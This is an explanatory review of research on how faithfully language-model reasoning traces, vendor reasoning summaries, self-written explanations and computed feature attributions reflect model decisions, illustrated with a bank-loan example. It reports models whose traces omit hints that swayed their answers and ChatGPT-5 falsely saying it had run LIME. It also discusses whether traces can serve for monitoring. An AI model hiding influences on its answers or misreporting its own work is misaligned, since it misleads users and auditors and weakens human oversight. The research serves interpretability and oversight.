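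| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Nearly all the traces counted as acknowledging the hint under the looser method, where just mentioning the professor could be enough. In almost half, Claude did not find that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. Such a trace might report the opinion, give an argument that looks independent and choose the same option. It is debatable whether that trace discloses the professor's influence.

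Young also found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1 than the 2025 study did, 74.8% against 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. A rate from a hint experiment therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it is not a general measure of the model's honesty. Even so, the judge found no acknowledgement of the hint in about a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's changed answers, and a reader of those traces would not have learned why the answer changed.

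### Was the answer settled before the trace?

Hint experiments change the prompt and let the model write its own trace, while other experiments change the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes into them, then had Claude models answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same after most of the trace is removed, the model did not need the removed part. The results varied greatly between tasks and also with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than either smaller or much larger models did.

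If deleting a step from a trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model could do without that step, but the step might still have contributed in the original run. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. When the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted, the model still answers 12. The model may have several ways to reach that answer, including plain recall, and can use another when one is blocked.

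Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that models can often give the same answer without a reasoning trace, but still follow a misleading trace when given one. They tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, using 50 correctly answered examples for each combination of model and task. Replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with a trace that argued for the wrong answer often had a much larger effect. When the task was to judge whether a statement contained an anachronism, the misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers, although having a trace improved accuracy on this task by only about one percentage point on average.

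So a test with a corrupted trace would show causal faithfulness here, but not that the models needed their own reasoning to reach the answer.

Cox and colleagues also tried to predict the final answer before the model had written any of the trace. As a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists at the last token before the trace, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the more closely a new question's list aligns with that direction, the higher its score for "yes". The next table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, one of the two largest models tested for accuracy on most tasks. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

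| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Prediction worked least well on logical deduction, where the trace helped most. One would expect this if the model works out those answers while writing the trace.

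The internal numbers might predict an answer because they reflect features of the question that usually lead to "yes", even if the model has not yet settled on an answer. The researchers therefore pushed these numbers along the direction they had found, and did so while the models were writing. This changed answers more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. Sometimes the trace changed to fit the new answer. One model that had judged a sports sentence correctly now wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and based its conclusion on that. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the conclusion no longer followed from them. However, the push continued while the model wrote the answer, so some of the effect may have been on the answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tested, the researchers predicted answers with some success but had little success changing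 them.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning traces after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and had the model answer at once. For Qwen3-4B, a small model, this forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote 760 more tokens on average.

The average combines very different results across tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool, its forced answer stayed the same from beginning to end in 97.7% of cases, compared with 58.6% for multiple-choice questions and 19.4% for mathematics problems with numerical answers. The paper's title fits tool choice very well, but in mathematics the model usually gave a different answer at some stage.

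The tokens after the answer last changes may still be part of the decision rather than an explanation of it. A model that checks its work and finds no mistake will keep the same answer, although the check could have changed it. A forced answer also doesn't show how confident the model is, so a guess that barely beats the alternatives looks the same as a near-certainty. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier to stop the reasoning when further change seemed unlikely. It saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by under 2%. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens reduced accuracy by about 4%, so a few of the later tokens were still affecting the result.

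### Unfaithful or only incomplete

Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation of the model's answer. They consider a trace faithful only if its reasoning is sound, it affects the conclusion, and it discloses all the relevant causes. A trace that omits a hint that influenced the answer does not disclose all the causes. A trace's reasoning is unsound if the model corrects an error without saying so. For example, a model may miscalculate the long side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later. Anyone following the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

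They suspect that the cause is partly how these networks work. A model processes many things in parallel, and several routes may contribute to one answer, while a trace can describe only one route at a time. Better training might not remove that mismatch entirely. They accept that a trace can be useful without matching the computation one-to-one, and they want people to keep using traces to communicate and to find errors, but they object to relying on them without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

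Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that too much weight is placed on hints. Any readable account leaves things out, so a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose traces failed to mention an influential hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested whether the models would mention the hint if given more attempts.

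For each question they sampled 128 responses and kept those in which the hint had changed the answer. If n responses remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the hint attributed to a Stanford professor, one model, Gemma 3 4B, came close to 0.9 at k = 16. The other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares marking an option, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all the hints, though most with the professor.

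Zaman and Srivastava read the rising curves as a sign that the traces are incomplete. On their reading, the hint shapes the reasoning every time, but only some traces mention it. The flat curves suggest that for some hints the models rarely or never produce a trace that mentions them. But faithful@k can be high even when most traces don't mention the hint. If 4 of 32 responses mention it, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is about 95%. A loan officer normally sees one trace, so the relevant figure is 12.5%.

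The model that judged whether traces mentioned the hint was also inaccurate. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the traces it flagged did not mention the hint, and it missed most of those that did. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of traces that didn't mention the hint, it would flag at least one in a set of 16 such traces 56% of the time. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because the curves for the other hints are flat, but the exact heights of the curves are unreliable.

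Their other main experiment doesn't depend on repeated attempts. They took a trace that the model had written under the influence of a hint, without mentioning it, and placed it after the original question with the hint removed. If the hinted answer becomes more likely than it was with the original trace, then the silent trace must be carrying some of the hint's influence. In symbols, with x for the question, c for the original trace, c′ for the trace written under the hint and p for the probability of the hinted answer, this indirect effect is the average of

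p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the question while keeping the original trace. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect.

The mediation results show that a trace can omit the hint and still differ in ways that change the answer, so it need not be a justification added to a decision already made. This weakens a common reading of the earlier hint experiments. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the 2023 design treats traces that never mention the bias as roughly the same across the cases compared, which makes a change in the answer seem to have bypassed the trace.

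A trace that passes on the professor's influence as an argument about the subject is causally faithful, but it still gives the reader a wrong idea of what changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace's failure to mention a hint does not prove that the trace had no effect on the answer, but Barez and colleagues are also right that a reader cannot take such a trace as a full account of the causes. Much of their disagreement is over whether the word "unfaithful" should cover omissions.

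### When the task requires the trace

An incomplete trace can still be enough for some purposes. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR asks whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might, though this seems to depend heavily on whether the model could have done the task without writing anything down.

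*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on easy and hard multiple-choice questions. The easy ones, from MMLU-Redux, mostly require recall. The hard ones, from GPQA-Diamond, are graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the final answer from the model's internal numbers. They also gave a second model the text up to that point and asked which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

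On the easy questions, the researchers could predict the answer from the internal numbers almost from the start, while the text still read like open deliberation. On the hard questions, predictions from the internal numbers and from the text both began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two rates still differed on the hard questions.

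Phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" appeared almost exclusively in responses where the internal prediction shifted a lot. They seem to reflect real uncertainty about the question as a whole, though individual phrases could not be consistently matched to individual shifts.

How difficult a question is depends on the model. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 variant that Boppana and colleagues tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance on the easy questions and improved sharply only in the second half of its trace. The full model, with 671 billion parameters, needed little reasoning for the same questions. As models improve, tasks that once required a trace may stop requiring one, and the traces for those tasks may become less informative. A simple loan decision, which a model can make in one token, may already count as easy.

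In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual steps. They had small Qwen3 models restart 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often the new attempts reached the original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it shifted that share by more than 10 percentage points. Almost every response to difficult competition mathematics problems contained at least one such step, while fewer responses to easier school problems did. But only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential.

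A step that is inconsequential by this measure can still be necessary. If a model computing Catalan numbers would always write 14 at a certain point, writing it does not change the chance of arriving at 42, even though the next calculation depends on it. The measure identifies the points where the outcome was still uncertain.

A hint can almost completely determine a model's answer before it starts reasoning. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B descriptions of everyday moral conflicts, with and without a cue suggesting the verdict. The share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, because the model was already very likely to agree with the cue whatever it wrote along the way.

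A step's wording is a poor guide to whether the step matters. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. The second found a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text, even the best scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but still did poorly on correct ones.

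## How the trace, its summary and the final explanation compare

Suppose the bank switches to a current reasoning model and asks it for a decision with a one-sentence explanation. The loan officer may then see a summary of the model's reasoning as well as the explanation in its reply, and both look like accounts of the same decision. The officer will usually not see the trace itself.

As before, x is the application with its instructions, t is the trace, y is the decision and e is the explanation. With s for the displayed summary, the product goes through four steps:

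t ~ P(t | x)

s ~ Q(s | t)

y ~ P(y | x, t)

e ~ P(e | x, t, y)

P is the model that makes the decision, and Q is whatever writes the summary. The decision and the explanation can both depend on the trace t, but neither depends on the summary s. Anthropic confirms that, for its Claude models, the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. A displayed summary therefore cannot be causally faithful, even if the trace is, and can at best report the trace accurately.

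### From the trace to the summary

A trace for the loan might read: "Repayments $1,863 a month, 43% of income. High. Never missed one, though. Church choir, so probably settled in the area, but not relevant? Usual cut-off is about 40%. A smaller loan would fit, but they want yes or no. Decline."

The model introduced the 40% cut-off, which was not in the bank's instructions, and the decision may depend on it. The trace may also omit something that affected the decision, since the hint experiments showed that details can change an answer without appearing in the trace. A summariser working from such a trace can only guess at the missing influence.

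Sometimes there is no trace to summarise, because Anthropic's recent models decide how much to reason on each request and may not reason at all on a simple one. Traces also vary in length, and OpenAI tells developers to expect between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

The companies' developer guides describe what happens next. The guides are undated, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover models released in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra). Google's *Gemini thinking* covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, which predate Gemini 4.

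| Company | What developers get by default | What they can request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No reasoning text from newer models; a summary from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models when reasoning is on | A summary |
| OpenAI | No reasoning text | A summary, with a choice of detail on some models |
| Google | The final output only | A summary, which may be empty |

All three companies withhold the raw trace from developers. According to Anthropic's older *extended thinking* guide, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. The table shows what developers receive; a developer who builds a chatbot on one of these models decides what its users see.

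A missing summary is hard to interpret. With Google's models, it can mean that the developer turned summaries off, that the model reasoned too little to produce one, or that the reasoning involved images. Anthropic returns some passages only in encrypted form for safety reasons.

For the loan, the summary might be: "I'm weighing the applicant's high debt burden against her clean payment record, and concluding that the debt is too high." This leaves out the choir, the smaller loan and the cut-off. The officer could have corrected a wrong cut-off, but can't tell from the summary that the model used one. The summary also adds the weighing of the payment record against the debt, since the trace only mentions the record.

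Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. But an auditor may need to see ideas that matter little for solving the task. For example, someone checking for religious bias would want to see the remark about the choir, even though it played no part in the arithmetic.

Omissions in the summary compound those in the trace. In Young's hint experiments, traces acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer about 70% of the time. If a summariser kept 80% of those acknowledgements (an invented figure), readers of the summaries would learn of the hint in 56% of cases. A summariser could also add a sensible reason that was not in the trace.

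OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary of about 75 words for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the question as straightforward, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with the decision to answer directly. The reply is "The capital of France is Paris." The summary thus includes an option that doesn't appear in the reply, which is useful if the model really considered it. Without the trace, a reader can't tell whether it did or whether the summariser expanded on something much shorter.

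Summaries are easy to mistake for traces because of their style. In a sample from Google Cloud's documentation, the summary for a quadratic equation is in the first person and includes the sentence "My gut tells me to try factoring". The documentation is also inconsistent about what users see. According to its introduction, Google's Agent Studio shows the "full thinking process", but a later passage describes the same display as a summary.

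Developers can find out how much text a summary replaces, because the companies charge for the full trace and report its length in tokens. If a 60-word summary replaces 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it must leave out most of the detail, but developers can't tell from the token count which details are missing.

Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between using software tools, such as saying that they have found a bug and are about to fix it. The model writes these updates for the person watching, not as part of its reasoning. Developers receive a summary of each update, and under one display setting they can't distinguish it from a summary of reasoning. A reader could then mistake a progress update for a record of how the model reached its decision.

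### From the trace to the explanation

When the model writes its explanation, it has the application, the trace and the decision in its context, whereas in the plain predict-then-explain order it had only the application and the word "Decline". It can now repeat considerations it wrote down before deciding, but it doesn't have to.

The explanation might be: "The applicant's debts take too large a share of her income, and her income is modest for a loan of this size." The first half restates the trace without the cut-off. The second half is new, because the trace contains no comparison of her income with the size of the loan.

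An added reason may still be true. The model may have responded to the income without mentioning it in the trace, which would make the explanation more complete than the trace. Or it may have added the remark because such sentences are common in loan refusal letters. Comparing the two texts shows that they differ, but not which is closer to the real reasons for the refusal. To find that out, the bank would have to change the income and run the application again.

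If the explanation mentions income and the summary doesn't, an officer who sees only the summary of the trace also can't tell whether the summariser left income out or the trace never mentioned it. An auditor of an open-weight model can compare the trace with the explanation and count the reasons that appear in one but not the other. When a commercial model's trace is hidden, the auditor would have to use the summary instead, and the count would mix the model's omissions with the summariser's.

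Mayne and colleagues also tested whether writing a trace first makes explanations more informative. They varied the amount of reasoning for two models and measured how well the explanations predicted each model's behavior, using the same percentage scale as in their test of assigned roles. They found a small gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no reliable gain for GPT-5.2. In a related comparison, Sonnet's explanations scored 33.9% with reasoning turned off and 39.8% at the highest setting.

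Most of the predictive value was therefore there without a separate trace. The explanations can't have been mere digests of traces, since with reasoning turned off there was nothing to digest. (The prompts did ask for the explanation before the answer in some cases, which gave the model a little room to reason in the reply.)

Across eight commercial models, the correlation between trace length and the usefulness of the explanation was slightly negative, from −0.018 to −0.061. Difficult questions may produce both longer traces and less predictable answers, so the correlation doesn't show that long reasoning makes explanations worse.

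### Asking for the reasons later

Suppose the bank's system prompts the model only for a decision, and the officer asks for the reasons the next day in the same conversation. The model may no longer have the reasoning trace from that decision, even though the conversation on the screen looks complete.

Anthropic keeps traces from earlier turns in context for Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, and its other recent models. For older models, including Haiku 4.5, it removes them once the user sends a new message. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 don't use earlier reasoning by default, while the GPT-5.6 models use it if it is available. The bank's software may also have to send the encrypted reasoning back with each new question, so a system that stores only the visible messages will lose it.

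Changing models can have the same effect. If the bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 for decisions and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for follow-up questions, the second model cannot read the first one's reasoning. OpenAI also removes earlier reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

The explanation then comes from P(e | x, y, q) instead of P(e | x, t, y, q), where q is the officer's question. The model has to find reasons for "Decline" in the application alone, as in the later-turn arrangement described earlier. It may well write the same sentence about debt in both cases, so the officer can't tell from that sentence whether the model had its trace.

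The officer could ask the model to write out its earlier reasoning rather than explain the decision. Several recent Claude models may refuse such requests, and Anthropic advises developers to read the summary instead.

### Which text is more informative?

Mayne and colleagues compared raw traces with final explanations from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 models, whose complete traces are available. Three other models predicted each Qwen model's answers to slightly altered questions, using either its trace or its explanation. Both improved the predictions, but the explanations consistently improved them more, even though they averaged 135 words and the traces averaged 722.

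Mayne and colleagues suggest two reasons. The prompt asks the model to state the important features only in the explanation, so the model may never single them out in a trace. The traces are also more than five times as long, so the predicting models may have more trouble finding the relevant information.

Neither reason implies that the traces are less faithful. Suppose the debt ratio really decided the loan. The explanation states this in one sentence, while the trace mentions it in one clause among remarks on the payment record, the choir and a smaller loan. Both texts include the real reason, but a reader trying to predict the next decision will probably do better with the explanation. The test measures how well a particular reader can use a text to predict decisions, so an accurate text can score badly because it is long or disorganised.

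The model writes its explanation with the trace in context, so the two texts aren't independent, and some of the explanation's predictive value may come from the trace. Shortening each trace to 135 words and repeating the test could help separate the effect of length from that of content. But whoever shortened the traces would have to decide what was important, and that decision may be much of what makes the explanations useful.

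The comparison also does not test causal faithfulness, since a decision can depend on a trace that does little to help predict other decisions. Still, if the bank wants to anticipate how a model like these will treat the next applicant, and has time to read only one text per decision, it should probably read the explanation.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

In the products described so far, the model knows its decision when it writes the explanation, so it can choose reasons to fit. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, tested a way to prevent this. Their models write a trace, and the software then uses it twice. In one run it adds the command "ANSWER" after the trace, and in the other it adds "EXPLAIN":

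y ~ P(y | x, t, ANSWER)

e ~ P(e | x, t, EXPLAIN)

When the model writes either the answer or the explanation, the other is not in its context, so it can't make the two agree by fitting one to the other.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five open-weight models to imitate simple classifiers, using 2,000 inputs for training and 200 for testing. One classifier adds up eight weighted numbers and checks whether the total is above zero. Another is a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of up to seven comparisons. The third, also a decision tree, applies invented mortgage-approval rules to real American applications.

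The traces are extremely short, such as "1,0,0,0,1" for one mortgage application. The first four digits show that the loan is more than 79% of the property's value, the applicant earns less than $110,000, the applicant is 34 or younger, and the debt ratio is no more than 40%. The last digit means that the lender issues the mortgage. The explanation puts each comparison into a sentence and ends with the decision, so the researchers could check automatically whether it matched the separate answer.

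They also trained models to produce answers and explanations without a trace. The table shows how often the two agreed for two of the five models.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, no trace | Llama 3 8B, with trace | Phi-4, no trace | Phi-4, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 63.0% | 96.5% | 47.0% | 99.5% |
| Seven-level tree | 48.0% | 100% | 50.5% | 100% |
| Mortgage tree | 82.5% | 100% | 83.0% | 100% |

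On the mortgage task, the five models' answers and explanations agreed in 82.0% to 87.5% of cases without a trace, and in 100% with one. Accuracy alone could account for much of the agreement without a trace. Llama's answers were right 84.0% of the time and its explanations 93.5%. If errors in the answers and explanations had been unrelated, the two would still have agreed in about 80% of cases, because on a yes-or-no question two correct results always match, and so do two wrong ones.

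The seven-level tree shows the difference between a correct explanation and a faithful one. Without a trace, 98.5% of Llama's explanations reached the right result, but only 47.5% of its answers did, which is no better than guessing. The explanations usually described the tree correctly but were almost unrelated to the answers. With a trace, both were right 74.5% of the time and made the same mistakes, so the explanations described the tree less accurately but reflected the model's answers better.

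The explanations also followed the traces in detail. On this task, every intermediate comparison in Llama's explanations matched the one in its trace, including the wrong ones. When the researchers randomly flipped digits in the traces, almost all the changes carried over into the explanations and answers, so by this test both depended on the trace.

That dependence may be shallow, because the last digit of the trace gives the decision. A model could copy only that digit into its answer and all the digits into its explanation. Agreement would then be perfect even if the comparisons in the explanation had no effect on the last digit.

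The tasks were also unusually favourable. Each had a known rule, and the researchers trained the models on traces and explanations that stated it correctly. A real loan decision has no such rule to copy, and a trace of several hundred words can contain many considerations. The model might base its decision on one of them and mention another in its explanation. The training data also gave the models no reason to leave out an embarrassing influence.

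A bank with an open-weight model could still try the method by generating one trace and then asking separately for the decision and the explanation. If the explanation supported approval but the decision was a refusal, the bank would know something was wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the choir might make the model treat the debt ratio more severely without appearing in the trace. The decision and the explanation could then agree because both followed from the same severe remarks about debt.

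## How feature attributions differ from written explanations

A bank can also study a decision by computing feature attributions, which don't rely on anything the model writes about the decision. Most methods run the model on altered versions of the application and need the probability it assigned to its answer. Many commercial models do not provide this probability. In that case, an analyst can estimate it by running the model many times on each version, or have the model write down how confident it is.

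### Computing an attribution

This example uses only two features of a new applicant, her income and job tenure. The model approves her with probability 0.9 given both features, 0.7 given only income, 0.6 given only job tenure, and 0.5 given neither.

The simplest method, occlusion, removes one feature at a time. With f for the approval probability, the attribution of a feature w in an application x is

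a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w).

Income gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and tenure gets 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. These add up to 0.5, although the two features together raised the probability by only 0.4. Each feature adds 0.1 more when the other is present, and occlusion counts that 0.1 twice.

Shapley values avoid the double counting by adding the features in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

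| Order | Income adds | Tenure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then tenure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tenure, then income | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The averages add up to exactly 0.4. For M features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other features and |S| is the number of features in it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The effects must add up to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

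LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of features and fits a simple linear function g to the results. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered copies and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions. Suppose the full application gets a weight of 1, each copy with one feature missing gets 0.5, and the copy with neither gets 0.25. Income then scores about 0.27 and tenure about 0.17. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear function may fit well if the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the original input.

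Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), require access to the model's weights. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. At each step, it calculates how fast the output would change with a small change in each input number:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

If income (a) and tenure (b) can each increase gradually from 0 to 1, an approval probability of 0.5 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.1ab matches the four probabilities above. Along the path, the rate of change for income rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and averages 0.25, while the rate for tenure averages 0.15. The results equal the Shapley values here, but they don't always. A language model receives each word as a long list of numbers, so analysts add up the results for all the numbers in a word's list.

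Feature attributions and written explanations need very different amounts of computation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) studied loans with 21 features, which have about 2.1 million possible combinations. Instead of testing every combination, it used four random orderings of the features and filled in missing features from five typical loans, which took about 440 model runs per loan. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reports that LIME's standard software makes 5,000 altered copies of an input by default. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025), a large study of multiple-choice questions, used only 500 copies for LIME and 25 steps for integrated gradients.

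| Method | Access needed | Model runs for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Probability of the answer | 22 for 21 features |
| LIME | Probability of the answer | 500 to 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Probability of the answer | About 2.1 million for 21 features |
| Sampled Shapley values | Probability of the answer | About 440 for 21 features |
| Integrated gradients | The model's weights | About 25, each with a gradient calculation |

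A prompted explanation costs only the extra tokens that the model writes.

### What numbers and sentences can express

Suppose one bank's model approves only applicants who have both a high income and a long job tenure. For an applicant with both, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Another bank's model approves anyone with at least one of the two, and each feature again gets 0.5 for the same applicant. The attributions are identical, but only the second bank would still approve the applicant after a change of job.

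A written explanation can easily specify whether two factors were both required or either was enough. It can also state a condition, such as approval if debt repayments fall below 35% of income, or an inference, such as that three jobs in two years suggest an unstable income. A feature attribution can show that the employment history counted against the applicant, but not what the model inferred from it.

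A feature attribution comes from a procedure that another analyst can repeat with the same model, settings and random seed. In a written explanation, a language model can state that two features are both required even if no one has tested an applicant with only one of them.

The scores a model gives can change with the wording of the prompt. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* compared the scores that models gave to the fields of database records under three styles of prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship, agreement between prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

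The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 most often replied that it had run LIME, and supplied the formulas, but it had not run it. In several replies it called the values "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said that it had not run the algorithm. Llama named various methods, sometimes different ones for similar records.

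### Weaknesses of computed attributions

A repeatable attribution can still be a poor measurement. Most methods have to run the model without a feature to find out what it contributes, and the altered input may be unlike anything the model would normally receive. SHAP software commonly replaces the missing feature's value with values from other cases, and Lundberg and Lee note that a common shortcut treats the features as independent. The loans that AlMarri and colleagues studied have both a grade from A to G and a finer sub-grade such as A1 or F3. If the software replaces only one of these, it can create a grade A loan with sub-grade F3, and the model's response to this impossible loan still counts towards the attribution.

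Deleting words from text can create the opposite problem, because the model's output may barely change. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT scored a sentence praising one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure films ever at 0.90, where 1 is fully positive. When the researchers cut the sentence to "One of the , movies .", the score was still 0.80. By that measure, the word "greatest" contributed very little, perhaps because the model could predict the missing words.

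The choice of baseline can reverse an attribution's sign. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, an applicant's income of $52,000 gets +0.12 against an average of $40,000 and −0.08 against an average of $60,000. So her income might count in her favour if the bank compares her with all applicants, but against her if it compares her with approved ones. Both results are correct, but a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

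Different methods also give different results. In the two-feature example, the same four probabilities gave attributions of 0.3 and 0.2 with occlusion, 0.27 and 0.17 with LIME, and 0.25 and 0.15 with Shapley values. All three methods ranked the features in the same order, but with more features they can disagree on which matters most. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work.

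An analyst who finds that a model's stated reasons differ from its attributions therefore can't assume that the stated reasons are wrong.

### Stated reasons compared with attributions

In an early comparison from 2023, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews and score every word from −1 to 1 for its importance. They then computed occlusion and LIME attributions for the same sentences and tested all three methods by removing the words with the highest scores. When ChatGPT classified the sentence before scoring its words, removing those words lowered its confidence by an average of 0.27 for its own scores, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. Other tests ranked the methods differently, and none was clearly best, even though the words scored as important differed greatly between methods.

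The test may have been too coarse to separate good scores from bad ones. The researchers could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it stated, usually a round number. When the explanation came first, removing one word left this number unchanged for 82.6% of words. ChatGPT's importance scores were also coarse, averaging fewer than three different values in an 18-word sentence. When the researchers put worked examples with finer scores in the prompt, ChatGPT tended to copy them. If "the" scored 0.163 in an example, it was likely to score 0.163 in a new sentence.

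AlMarri and colleagues made the comparison for lending, using real loans from the American platform LendingClub. They had three small open-weight models estimate the probability that a borrower would repay in full, and computed SHAP values for 250 loans. Separately, they asked each model whether a named feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. All three models classified the effect of the debt-to-income ratio as negative. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen agreed with this classification. For Gemma, the most accurate of the three, the SHAP values suggested that high debt ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

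A loan officer who asked Gemma about debt would thus have received a sensible answer that conflicted with the measurements. But the question did not include a loan, so the answer was a general statement about lending rather than an explanation of a particular decision. The models also wrote a short explanation for each loan, but the published comparison covers only the general statements, for two features. The SHAP values are also rough, because they use four orderings per loan and the features overlap. In the SHAP values for a conventional model trained on the same data, higher interest rates even appeared to go with better predicted repayment, perhaps because the sub-grade already carried most of the information about risk.

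*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* gives the clearest evidence that computed attributions can identify the features a model relies on better than prompted scores can. Across three models and ten datasets, the researchers removed the highest-scoring features, from 10% up to 90%, and measured how well the model could still match records. If the scores pick out the features the model relies on, performance drops early and the area under the performance curve is small. For whole fields, prompted scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while computed attributions stayed below 0.1.

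This measure favours the computed methods because, like the measure itself, they change the input and check how the answer changes. Still, the gap was large and appeared with all three models. Claude's prompted scores were also far less faithful when its answer was wrong, except when the prompt included worked examples. The computed attributions were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers, which helps auditors, who often investigate mistakes.

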